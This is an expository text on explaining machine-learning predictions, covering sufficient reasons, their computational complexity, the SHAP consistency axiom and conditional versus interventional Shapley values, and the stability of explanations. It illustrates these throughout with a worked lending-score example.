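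Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, tested how much detail faithful explanations need. Their models were formulas that a program had fitted to data, a technique called symbolic regression. One language model described a formula in words, and a second tried to reconstruct the formula from the description alone. The researchers compared the two formulas on 200 random inputs and accepted the description if the largest difference was within 2% of the standard deviation of the data's output values. If not, they asked for more detail, up to five levels:

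1. the overall trend
2. each term and the direction of its effect
3. the relative size of the effects
4. curves and interactions
5. a full account of every term

Of the 250 runs on five datasets, 84% produced a faithful description. Of these, 63.3% succeeded at the second level of detail and only 16.2% needed the fourth or fifth. A single sentence about the trend was rarely enough. Larger formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation between a formula's size and the level it needed was only 0.28.

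This is encouraging for short explanations, but a correlation of 0.28 is weak evidence that length hardly depends on complexity. The formulas were all small, with 3 to 17 components. On four of the datasets, the needed level varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between different formulas, and such random variation tends to lower a correlation. The 16% of runs that failed at every level have no needed level to count, and some of those formulas may have been too complex for the language model to describe. The levels also measure length only loosely. A second-level description is supposed to give only terms and directions, but nobody could reconstruct most formulas so precisely without the coefficients, so the descriptions probably contained more than they were supposed to.

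In *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026) had seven language models explain their answers to science questions, then rewrite the explanations with 10% to 90% fewer words. They used a small separate model to measure how strongly each version supported the correct answer. Moderate cuts often did little to weaken that support, but extreme cuts did weaken it. However, the small model already gave the correct English answer an average probability of about 81% without an explanation, which left little for an explanation to add. The test also doesn't measure whether an explanation describes how the model that wrote it reached its answer.

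A lender could use levels of detail like those of Mayrhuber and colleagues instead of choosing a single length. The refusal letter might begin "We refused your application because of your short credit history combined with repayment concerns", then offer the points for each factor, and then the full rule. An applicant who wanted to contest the decision could read all of it. The first sentence still has to be true on its own, because many applicants will stop there.

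## Shortest reasons that guarantee a prediction

An explanation can leave out most of the input and still justify a decision, as long as nothing it omits could have changed that decision. *Sufficient reasons* meet this standard. A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the model's prediction whatever the other features are, and from which we can't drop anything without losing that guarantee. If *f* is the decision, a set of features *S* guarantees the prediction for *x* when

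*f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *y* that agrees with *x* on *S*

The refused applicant has exactly two sufficient reasons: {missed payment, short history} and {high debt, short history}. Anyone with a missed payment and a short history scores at least 55, so the lender refuses them whatever their debt and income. Neither fact is enough alone, because someone with only the short history scores 25, someone with only the missed payment scores 40, and both get the loan. The same calculation applies with high debt in place of the missed payment.

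Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, introduced these reasons as "prime-implicant explanations". In logic, a prime implicant is a set of conditions that guarantees a formula is true, and would not if any condition were removed. They converted a probabilistic classifier into a diagram of simple questions that gives the same decisions, then read the reasons off the diagram. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, extended the approach to any model that we can write as a set of logical constraints, including neural networks. They named the reasons after abduction, the search for hypotheses that would account for an observation.

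The guarantee is stricter than the sufficiency score for rationales, which compares the applicant with a single baseline. A sufficient reason also can't include anything unnecessary for the guarantee, such as the applicant's favourite colour.

### Finding a reason by deletion

Ignatiev and colleagues find a reason by trying to delete each fact in turn:

1. Start with every feature fixed at its actual value.
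2. Free one feature, and check whether any values of the freed features would change the prediction.
3. If none would, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again for good.
4. Repeat until every feature has had one turn.

For the refused applicant, this gives:

| Feature freed | Facts still fixed | Lowest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed payment | high debt, short history, low income | 60 | leave free |
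| high debt | short history, low income | 30 | fix again |
| short history | high debt, low income | 45 | fix again |
| low income | high debt, short history | 55 | leave free |

The facts that remain are high debt and short history. Starting with the high debt instead would have produced the other reason.

Each feature needs to be checked only once, because if freeing it breaks the guarantee while many others are fixed, freeing it will also break the guarantee when fewer of those are fixed. Four features therefore take four checks, although there are sixteen possible sets.

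The checks take the most computation. Ignatiev and colleagues write a neural network's computation as equations and inequalities, and a solver searches for an input that matches the fixed features but gets a different prediction. The algorithm frees the feature being checked only if the solver proves that no such input exists.

The order of deletion can greatly change the reason the user sees. On images of handwritten digits, freeing pixels from the top left corner first produced reasons made up of pixels at the bottom of the picture. Ignatiev and colleagues accept that these reasons are logically correct but give little hint of why the network chose the digit, and they suggest freeing the pixels furthest from the centre first. Every order leads to a true reason, but choosing an order because its results look sensible selects for plausibility, and the user won't see the stranger reasons that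 were equally true.

### Reasons that omit an influence

Both of the applicant's reasons are true, minimal and sufficient, yet each leaves out a fact that the other includes. They are consistent because a reason is sufficient if its facts were enough for the decision, whether or not other facts would also have been enough.

To mention every influence on the decision, we need to look at all the reasons. The short history is in both, the missed payment and the high debt are in one each, and the low income is in neither. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) studies how hard it is to decide whether a feature is relevant, meaning that it belongs to at least one sufficient reason. A computer can decide this quickly for a decision tree, but the paper places the problem in a much harder complexity class for neural networks.

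By this definition, the low income is irrelevant to the refusal even though it adds five points to the score. The three relevant facts include everything that could matter to the decision, but together they aren't a sufficient reason, because one of them is redundant. A plain list of the three also wouldn't show that the short history with either the missed payment or the debt is enough for a refusal.

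Showing every reason separately would avoid this, but there may be too many. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a US representative's party from 16 votes. One representative's classification as a Republican had 30 sufficient reasons, and even the shortest included nine votes.

### Subset-minimal and smallest reasons

The applicant's two reasons are equally long, but reasons for the same prediction can differ in length. Shih and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides university admissions from four features: work experience, whether this is a first application, the entrance exam and grades. It admits a student who is positive on all four, and there are three sufficient reasons for this:

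- work experience and grades
- work experience, first application and exam
- first application, exam and grades

All three are *subset-minimal*, because dropping any fact breaks the guarantee. Only the pair is *smallest*, meaning no other sufficient reason has fewer facts. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) calls the two properties "minimal" and "minimum", common terms that are easy to misread.

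Deletion guarantees only a subset-minimal reason. In the admissions example, it finds the pair if it starts by freeing the first application or the exam, but ends with three facts if it starts with the work experience or the grades.

A smallest reason takes far more computation to find than a subset-minimal one, and may be only slightly shorter. Ignatiev and colleagues trained small networks, with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, on twelve datasets with 9 to 32 features. Their better solver took less than a second on average to find a subset-minimal reason. The search for smallest reasons failed to finish on three of the datasets within the half hour allowed for each. On the other nine, the smallest reasons used 53% of the features on average, against 58% for the subset-minimal ones. The trade-off is probably worse for larger networks.

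The length of a reason also depends on the model. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks and found reasons of three to five votes for the same member of the House. They call this an impressive result and suggest that neural networks may generalise better than Shih and colleagues' classifier. I don't think the lengths support this. They show that a few votes are enough to settle these networks' predictions. That could be good or bad, since a model that classified everyone as a Republican would need no votes at all.

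### Accepting less than certainty

A single exceptional combination of values is enough to break a guarantee. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, note the complaint that sufficient reasons may be too rigid for practical use, and study a version that allows some exceptions. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, had called a set of features *S* *δ-relevant* if

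P( *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) given that *y* agrees with *x* on *S* ) ≥ δ

Here δ is the certainty that the reader demands, and each unmentioned yes-or-no feature is equally likely to be on or off. The best explanations of the refusal are then:

| Facts allowed | Best choice | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 37.5% |
| 1 | short history | 75% |
| 2 | short history, with either the missed payment or the high debt | 100% |

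Raising the required certainty from 70% to 80% increases the number of facts needed from one to two. Wäldchen and colleagues compare this trade-off to the one between size and distortion in data compression, and *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) develops the comparison.

The 75% depends heavily on the assumption about unmentioned facts. If one applicant in ten had a missed payment and, independently, one in ten had high debt, a short history alone would lead to refusal only 19% of the time. The two-fact reasons would still give 100%. The main attraction of a guarantee is that nobody has to know how common each kind of applicant is.

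*Anchors*, a popular method from 2018, works on a similar principle. An anchor is a rule such as "short history and missed payment". Its precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the input being explained, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. The method looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those with high enough precision, typically 95%.

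If all sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common, "short history" has 75% precision and 50% coverage. Adding the missed payment raises precision to 100% but lowers coverage to 25%. Coverage can also be used to choose between reasons of the same length. If high debt were much more common than missed payments, the rule with high debt would apply to more people than the rule with a missed payment, so the method would select it.

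Shih and colleagues describe an anchor as a probabilistic extension of a prime-implicant explanation. Unlike prime-implicant methods, the anchors method estimates precision by running the model on sampled inputs, so it needs no access to the model's internals but can miss rare exceptions.

Allowing exceptions also breaks the deletion algorithm. In an example from Arenas and colleagues, a model with three yes-or-no features outputs yes if all three are on or if at most one is on. Suppose the input has all three on and the required certainty is 62.5%. Fixing all three features gives 100%, but fixing any two gives 50%, so the algorithm stops immediately and returns all three. Fixing nothing gives 62.5%, because the model outputs yes for five of the eight possible inputs. The shortest explanation is therefore empty, but the algorithm can't reach it by deleting one feature at a time.

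### The cost of computing reasons

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how hard such questions are for different kinds of model. "Fast" below means that the time grows at most as a polynomial in the size of the model:

| Task | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a set guarantees the prediction | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
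| Find a subset-minimal reason | fast | fast | one such check per feature |
| Find the size of the smallest reason | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the unmentioned combinations that give a certain prediction | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

No task labelled "complete" has a fast algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For a neural network, even checking one candidate reason is hard, and finding the smallest means searching through many candidates. The smallest reason is much easier to find for a linear model, because we can add facts one at a time, starting with those that most strongly favour the decision, until the remaining facts can't change it. Smallest reasons are hard to find for decision trees, which is slightly surprising because these models are known for being easy to interpret.

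Probabilistic reasons are even harder to find. For a decision tree, a computer can quickly calculate the probability of the prediction given a set of facts, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes how to do so by going through the tree's paths. But Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm finds even a subset-minimal probabilistic reason for every tree and every δ. Such reasons can be found quickly for trees in which switching a feature on can never turn a yes into a no. The lending rule has this property if "yes" means refusal.

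Some researchers accept weaker requirements. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) relaxes the definition of a δ-relevant set so that minimal sets are fast to find for decision trees. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) also considers sets from which we can't drop any single fact, which are fast to find for several kinds of model. In the three-feature example, the explanation with all three facts would meet this condition.

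Wäldchen and colleagues show that for logical circuits, which we can treat as a special case of neural networks, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of a given size exists is NP^PP-complete for any δ from ½ up to but not including 1. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a set within a factor of *d*^(1−α) of the smallest, where *d* is the number of features and α is any number above 0. The full set of features is at most *d* times the size of the smallest set, so this result rules out almost any useful approximation guarantee.

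These results are about the worst case. Arenas and colleagues solved practical instances for decision trees with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true.

### Guarantees over impossible inputs

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur. Suppose the lender only refinanced large debts, so every applicant had high debt. A short history would then be enough for refusal, but both sufficient reasons would still cite a second fact, only to rule out debt-free applicants, which this lender doesn't have.

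This objection is much more serious for images, because nearly all combinations of pixel values are meaningless noise. Ignatiev and colleagues computed reasons for small networks that distinguished two handwritten digits, and these reasons contained 64% of the 784 pixels on average and took about 53 seconds each. They found no smallest reason within an hour.

The guarantee can be restricted to inputs that can occur. This never makes the shortest reason longer, because a reason that works for all inputs also works for the possible ones. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) uses background knowledge to exclude impossible inputs. In the refinancing example, that knowledge is the statement "everyone has high debt", and the reason is then only as reliable as that statement. For photographs, nobody can write down a rule that separates real ones from noise. Checking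 a reason against a learned model of realistic inputs is also difficult, and *Hard to Explain* (2024) is about the computational hardness of such explanations.

Research on neural networks usually restricts the domain more crudely, by allowing each freed pixel to change only slightly. Boumazouza and colleagues allow a change of 0.05 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. This makes the solver's task easier but weakens the guarantee, which then holds only if the freed pixels stay close to their original values. If no slight change to the image can alter the prediction, the empty set is a valid reason, and the user learns nothing from it about which parts of the image the network used. Boumazouza and colleagues leave such images out of their averages.

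Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, used small regions of this kind to check anchors. The anchors guaranteed the prediction for only 25% of handwritten digits, 3% of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and 17% of traffic signs. The test is a bit unfair, because anchors are only meant to hold with high probability and a single exception fails the check. Still, the results show that an anchor can't be relied on as a guarantee, even for inputs close to the original.

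### Larger networks

The anchors took about a second or less per image, whereas Bassan and colleagues' method took from two minutes to nearly three hours. Their method was still 36% to 56% faster than running the deletion algorithm on the full network. It merges units that behave alike to form a much smaller network, whose outputs are ranges that contain the original outputs. If a set of pixels guarantees the prediction in the small network, it also does so in the original. Otherwise, it is unknown whether the set guarantees the prediction in the original, so the method splits some of the merged units and tries again.

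Other work speeds up the solver. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) simplifies the constraints that describe the network, and *Slice and Explain* (2026) divides the input domain into slices.

Boumazouza and colleagues try to free many features at once. Features that can be freed individually can't always be freed together. In the lending model, the prediction is still a refusal if either the missed payment or the high debt is removed, but not if both are. Their method therefore calculates how much each feature could reduce the model's margin in the worst case, and frees a group only if the combined reduction can't change the prediction.

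Suppose the method used only a lower limit on the lending score, equal to 10 plus 15 for each of the missed payment, the high debt and the short history, plus 5 for the low income. This limit is valid, although it underestimates the scores of applicants with just one of the first two. The refused applicant is 10 points above the threshold. Letting income vary could lower the score by 5 points, which is safe, but letting debt vary could apparently lower it by 15. The method would keep three facts, one more than necessary. It then recalculates the limits with fewer features free to vary, which can show that more of them are safe to drop.

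On one traffic-sign network, this produced reasons with 322 features in 7 seconds, while VeriX+, the leading earlier method, produced reasons with 338 features in 185 seconds. Boumazouza and colleagues say that their reasons are consistently smaller, but on another of the four networks they were larger than those from VeriX+ (333 features against 313). They also report the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network.

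*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) deals with solvers that run out of time. The usual method keeps a pixel whenever the solver can't decide, which mixes pixels that matter with pixels the solver couldn't rule out. On a network with about 230,000 units, the usual method took four hours per handwritten digit and kept 452 pixels, without proving that any were needed. The paper's method puts undecided pixels in a separate group and lets them vary in later checks, which makes it easier to find an input that changes the prediction. It took 74 minutes and kept 457 pixels. The solver found a changed prediction for 207 of them, and the other 249 or so remained undecided.

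The 207 pixels are more informative than an undivided list of 452, but they aren't all strictly necessary. The undecided pixels were varying too, so the first group can include a pixel that we could safely free if the undecided ones were fixed. This happens to one feature in De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban's nine-feature example. The averages also cover only three images, and the network had been trained to resist small changes to its input.

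## The consistency axiom behind Shapley values

A sufficient reason gives facts that were enough for a decision, but it does not assign points to them as an attribution does. Additive completeness alone lets a lender divide the refused applicant's 50 points in almost any way. The usual argument for the Shapley division is that it also satisfies consistency, a requirement that compares what one feature does in two different models.

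### The axiom and the theorem

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee set out the argument in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP. Suppose we change a model so that a feature adds at least as much to the output as before, whichever other features are already present. Consistency requires that the feature's attribution doesn't fall. In symbols, let *v_f*(*S*) be the output of model *f* when only the features in *S* are present, and let *g* be the changed model:

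if *v_g*(*S* with *i*) − *v_g*(*S*) ≥ *v_f*(*S* with *i*) − *v_f*(*S*) for every set *S* without *i*, then φᵢ(*g*) ≥ φᵢ(*f*)

Lundberg and Lee combine consistency with local accuracy, their name for additive completeness, and missingness, which requires zero attribution for any feature already absent from the input. According to their theorem, only Shapley values satisfy all three.

The theorem is false as stated. It adapts Young's 1985 result about cooperative games, which also assumed symmetry, the rule that interchangeable features get equal shares. Lundberg and Lee thought consistency made symmetry redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* works one out in full, adding the features in one fixed order and crediting each with the change it makes. If the missed payment always comes first, the refused applicant's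 attributions are 30, 0, 15 and 5. They add up to 50 and satisfy consistency, because a feature that adds more in every context also adds more at its own place in the order. The theorem holds if symmetry is also assumed.

The proof relies on applying consistency in both directions. If a feature makes the same contributions in two models, its attribution can't be lower in either, so it must be equal in both. We can therefore delete any part of a model that doesn't involve the feature. Write M, D, H and L for the missed payment, high debt, short history and low income. The lending score is then 10 + 30M + 30D − 30MD + 15H + 5L, and the argument goes as follows:

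1. In a model with a constant output, all features are interchangeable and there is nothing to divide, so each gets 0. A feature that a model never uses makes the same contributions as in a constant model, so it also gets 0.
2. H appears only in 15H. In the model 15H, the other features get 0, so H gets 15. In the same way, L gets 5.
3. M appears in 30M and −30MD, so its attribution is the same as in the model 30M − 30MD.
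4. D appears in that smaller model only through −30MD. In the model −30MD, the two features are interchangeable and share −30, so D gets −15.
5. With both marks on, 30M − 30MD is 0. The attributions of M and D must add up to 0, so M gets 15.

Swapping M and D in the last three steps gives D its 15 in the full model. Young's proof builds up any model this way, one product term at a time.

### Two trees with a fever and a cough

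Many older importance scores break the axiom. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) demonstrates this with two small decision trees that predict a risk from fever and cough. Tree A outputs 80 for someone with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Tree B does the same but adds 10 whenever there is a cough. Cough therefore matters more in tree B, whether or not there is a fever.

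Tree A splits on fever first, while tree B splits on cough first. If all four combinations are equally common, the scores are:

| Measure | Cough in A | Cough in B | Fever in A | Fever in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 40 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| Gain | 800 | 625 | 400 | 800 |
| Split count | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| SHAP | 30 | 35 | 30 | 30 |

The Saabas method follows one person down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average prediction at its split. Gain is the reduction in squared error from a feature's splits across the dataset, and split count is simply the number of splits. All three lower cough's score when the model comes to depend on it more, because they reward features for their position in the tree. (The Saabas and SHAP rows are for a patient with both symptoms.)

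This is a strong argument against using those scores to compare models. Lundberg and colleagues also argue that without consistency we can't meaningfully compare two features within one model. That second argument requires symmetry as well. Fever and cough are interchangeable in tree A, so they should have equal scores there. Given that equality, cough's larger role in tree B means it should score higher than fever.

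They also asked 34 people to divide tree A's 60 points of added risk between the symptoms, and an equal split was the most common answer. The survey supports symmetry more than consistency, since nobody had to divide the risk in tree B. It also measures plausibility, meaning what people find natural.

### A lender that stops reading debt

Suppose the lender replaces its model with a second one that adds 30 points for a missed payment alone:

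score = 10 + 30 × (missed payment) + 15 × (short credit history) + 5 × (low income)

The refused applicant still scores 60. In the first model, the missed payment added 30 points without high debt and nothing with it. It now adds 30 either way, so consistency requires its attribution to be at least the earlier 15, and its Shapley value is 30. High debt now adds nothing in any context, so its attribution may not exceed its earlier 15, and its Shapley value falls to 0.

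The axiom applies only when a feature's contributions all move in the same direction or stay the same. Suppose the lender instead added the 30 points only for applicants with both a missed payment and high debt. The missed payment's contribution would fall from 30 to 0 without high debt and rise from 0 to 30 with it. The axiom therefore doesn't constrain the Shapley values, which are 15, 15, 15 and 5, as in the original model. But clearing the missed payment would now lower the applicant's score to 30 and secure the loan, whereas in the original model it wouldn't change the score.

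A larger Shapley value therefore doesn't mean that changing that fact is more likely to change the decision. Even within the original model, the missed payment and the short history both have 15 points, but only removing the short history would have led to a loan. Low income has 5 points and never changes the decision. These numbers also don't show that any fact causes people to default, because they are calculated only from the lender's score.

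Lundberg and colleagues offer a partial remedy, SHAP interaction values, which separate each feature's own effect from its joint effects. For the original model, these values match the exact five-number explanation given earlier, with −30 for the missed payment and the debt together. For the model that requires both facts, they assign 30 to the pair and 0 to each fact alone, so they distinguish the two models.

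### Two ways to leave a feature out

So far, an absent mark has been one that is switched off. SHAP's original definition treats an absent feature as unknown and averages over its possible values, and researchers disagree about which average to use:

conditional: *v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(X) given that X agrees with *x* on *S* ]

interventional: *v*(*S*) = E[ *f*( *x* on *S*, X on the other features ) ]

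Here X is a randomly chosen applicant. The conditional version averages over the applicants who share the known facts. The interventional version averages over all applicants, after replacing the corresponding facts about each one with the known facts and leaving the rest unchanged.

Suppose half the lender's applicants have both a missed payment and high debt, and the other half have neither. Half also have a short history and half a low income, independently of everything else. The average score is 35 under both lending models, which leaves 25 points to explain:

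| Model and average | Missed payment | High debt | Short history | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first model, conditional | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| first model, interventional | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| second model, conditional | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| second model, interventional | 15 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The second model's score doesn't depend on debt, but conditional Shapley values give debt as much credit as the missed payment. Applicants with high debt have also missed a payment, so knowing that someone has high debt raises their expected score. Conditional Shapley values are the same for both models because the models give every real applicant the same score.

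Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example and conclude that conditional averages are the wrong choice. They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, so to find the effect of one input we should set it by hand and leave the others as they were. It doesn't matter whether debt causes missed payments in real life, because we are changing only the numbers given to the model.

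The SHAP software had used interventional averages to approximate conditional ones, assuming that features are independent. If Janzing and colleagues are right, the interventional averages were the better choice, and efforts to approximate the conditional averages more closely were making the explanations worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi explain how a method that satisfies these axioms can credit an unused feature. The axioms hold for *v*, which depends on both the model and the data, but people read them as guarantees about the model. This affects consistency too. Suppose half the applicants have a missed payment and half have high debt, but only one in ten has both. If we add a separate 30 points for high debt to the second lending model, the missed payment still adds 30 points in every context, yet its conditional Shapley value for the refused applicant falls from 19.5 to 15. In this data,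 a missed payment makes high debt less likely, so it lowers the expected points from debt. The axiom still holds for *v*, but its plain-English version fails. The interventional value is 15 in both models.

As a fix, they propose Baseline Shapley, the version with fixed reference values, and prove that it is the only method that satisfies a list of axioms about the model itself. It requires choosing a baseline, which they consider useful. For a refused borrower, they suggest a baseline that matches the borrower on anything unchangeable, such as age, so that all the credit goes to facts the borrower could change.

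Defenders of conditional values have a reasonable reply. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises the argument by Aas, Jullum and Løland that interventional averages require running the model on inputs that never occur, which can produce implausibly large attributions for strongly correlated features. In the example above, the model would have to score people with a missed payment and no high debt, although the lender has never seen such a person. A complicated model could give them very strange scores. Frye and colleagues proposed a compromise that intervenes on features but fills in the rest only with realistic combinations.

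The choice between the two averages depends on the purpose of the explanation. An auditor who wants to know whether a model reads a forbidden feature needs interventional values, since conditional values could be nonzero even if the model ignores that feature. Someone who wants to know how learning a fact about a person changes their expected score needs conditional values. Conditional values can also draw attention to a feature that the model doesn't read but for which it uses a close substitute.

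Reports of "SHAP values" often don't make clear which kind they contain, and papers disagree about which kind is usual. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional one the most common. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) lists KernelSHAP, LinearSHAP and TreeSHAP, three widely used algorithms, as interventional.

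### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

Another criticism applies whichever average we choose. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) found predictions for which an irrelevant feature, one that belongs to no sufficient reason, had a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this can happen in models with arbitrarily many yes-or-no features.

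*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* has an example with only two features:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 |
| on | off | 1 |
| off | on | 1.5 |
| off | off | −0.5 |

For the input with both features on, the first feature guarantees the output of 1 and the second makes no difference. But if all four inputs are equally likely, the Shapley value of the first feature is 0 and that of the second is 0.25. Learning the first feature before the second raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, while learning it after the second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes cancel.

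The features are independent here, so the conditional and interventional values are the same. Using a fixed baseline doesn't help much either. If both features are off in the baseline, the relevant feature gets 0.5 and the irrelevant one gets 1.

Some researchers acknowledge SHAP's limitations but defend it by pointing to its contributions to discoveries in leading journals and to the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* quotes them and replies that popularity can't establish rigour. This is a fair reply about citations, but a discovery confirmed by other means is some evidence that SHAP gave useful guidance.

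*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which predates these criticisms, contains a better defence. It treats Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets as equally valid kinds of explanation. Shapley values average a feature's importance over a neighbourhood of inputs, while a sufficient set concerns one input alone.

In the lending model, a long credit history alone guarantees the loan, so if an applicant with a long history also has a missed payment and high debt, those two features are irrelevant to the decision. If we write 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, and treat all sixteen kinds of applicant as equally common, the Shapley values are about 0.46 for the history and −0.04 each for the missed payment and the debt. Huang and Marques-Silva would count the two negative values as errors. A defender could reply that missed payments and high debt do count against applicants in general,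 which is true of this model. Both views have merit, but the defence works only if the reader knows that the values are averages over other possible applicants. A reader who takes a score of 0 to mean "this played no part in my case" can be badly wrong.

### Changing the game

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, don't reject Shapley values. They blame the function *v*, and replace the average output with a test of whether the known facts guarantee the prediction:

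*v*(*S*) = 1 if fixing *S* guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

The Shapley formula then measures how often a feature completes a guarantee when we add the features in random order. For the refused applicant, the short history gets 2/3, the missed payment and the high debt get 1/6 each, and the low income gets 0. A feature gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores add up to 1, so they no longer account for the lender's points.

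A tool called nuSHAP estimates these scores. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* found that its rankings often differed greatly from SHAP's. The paper scored the similarity of their top five features from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical rankings), giving most weight to the first few. The average ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree on a small flower dataset to 0 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. This shows that the two tools measure different things, but not which is more useful, because the comparison has no independent standard. In these experiments, nuSHAP also tested each guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so it would have missed any exception outside the sample.

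*Shapley Revisited* (2025) studies how much individual facts in a database contribute to a query's answer. It finds the same fault in SHAP and suggests related measures to fix it. Like nuSHAP, these measures keep the Shapley formula's general approach but change what it divides.

### Objections that reach the axiom

Shapley values satisfy consistency whatever *v* is, even when *v* is the guarantee test. The disputes over averages and relevance are therefore about which *v* to use, and someone could accept every criticism without giving up the axiom. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes a broader objection, that dividing a total among players doesn't match the purposes for which people want explanations. That is a reason to doubt that explanations should divide credit at all, but it doesn't show that a fair division should violate consistency.

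Integrated gradients raises a more direct challenge. In the earlier model, which returns the smaller of two numbers, *a* and *b*, integrated gradients gives *a* all the credit for an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). A second model returns the smaller of 3*a* and *b*/3. Both models output 1 for this input and 0 if either feature is at its baseline, so each feature makes the same contributions in both models, and consistency requires it to get the same attribution in both. But integrated gradients gives *b* all the credit in the second model, because *b* now limits the output on the way from the baseline to the input.

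Anyone who finds those answers sensible has to reject the consistency axiom. The axiom covers only cases where each feature is fully present or fully absent, which loses no information when the features are yes-or-no marks like the lender's. If the lender recorded debt in dollars, the axiom would not cover the model's behavior between no debt and the applicant's actual debt.

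## Consistency across inputs, models and methods

Besides the consistency axiom, researchers use "consistency" more loosely to mean agreement between explanations of similar inputs, explanations of similar models, or explanations from different methods. This agreement is easy to measure because it doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. But explanations can agree even when all of them are wrong, and correct explanations sometimes have to differ.

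### Similar inputs

An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs to one model. Yeh and colleagues measure instability by the largest change in the attributions within a distance *r* of the input. Bhatt and colleagues take the average change over randomly chosen inputs nearby:

maximum sensitivity = max over *y* within *r* of *x* of ‖ φ(*y*) − φ(*x*) ‖

average sensitivity = E over *y* near *x* of ‖ φ(*y*) − φ(*x*) ‖

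Here φ(*x*) is the list of attributions for input *x*, and the double bars denote the distance between two lists. One outlier among the nearby inputs can determine the maximum, but it has little effect on the average.

One reason to want stable explanations is that people tend to apply an explanation of one case to cases that look the same, as Subhash and colleagues note. They also describe attacks that alter a medical image imperceptibly, so that the model's output stays the same but the heatmap no longer points to the tumour.

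For the lending model, the smallest possible change is to switch one mark. The refused applicant has four such neighbours, and the attributions change by these amounts:

| Attribution | Maximum sensitivity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| the same four numbers for everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 21.2 | 15.6 |
| single removals | 30 | 20 |

The constant explanation scores best, although it is unrelated to the model. Yeh and colleagues point out this flaw themselves. Neither formula uses the model's output, so neither can show that an explanation is false.

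The other two methods' explanations change most when the applicant clears either the missed payment or the debt, and they should. With both marks on file, clearing the missed payment has no effect, but without the debt, the missed payment alone accounts for the 30 points and clearing it would secure the loan. The score is 60 in both cases. *Properties of Explanations* calls high stability "always desirable", with an exception for small changes that strongly affect the prediction, but here the explanation has to change even though the prediction doesn't.

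Clearing a debt is arguably not a small change, but an earlier example shows the same problem with a small one. In that model, the refusal score rises by 1.5 points per $1,000 of debt up to $40,000, then falls by 1 point per $1,000. Borrowers who owe $39,900 and $40,100 have nearly the same score, yet a little more debt would raise the first borrower's score and lower the second's. A stable explanation would be nearly the same for both borrowers, so it would mislead one of them.

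Subhash and colleagues recommend limiting how much faithfulness an explanation may lose, and making it as stable as possible within that limit. They also distinguish the explanation's sensitivity from the model's. If the model is highly sensitive to changes in the input, a faithful explanation may have to be too. An explanation that is much more sensitive than the model is more suspicious, and Yeh and colleagues show that its infidelity must be large for some nearby input.

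### What smoothing does to faithfulness

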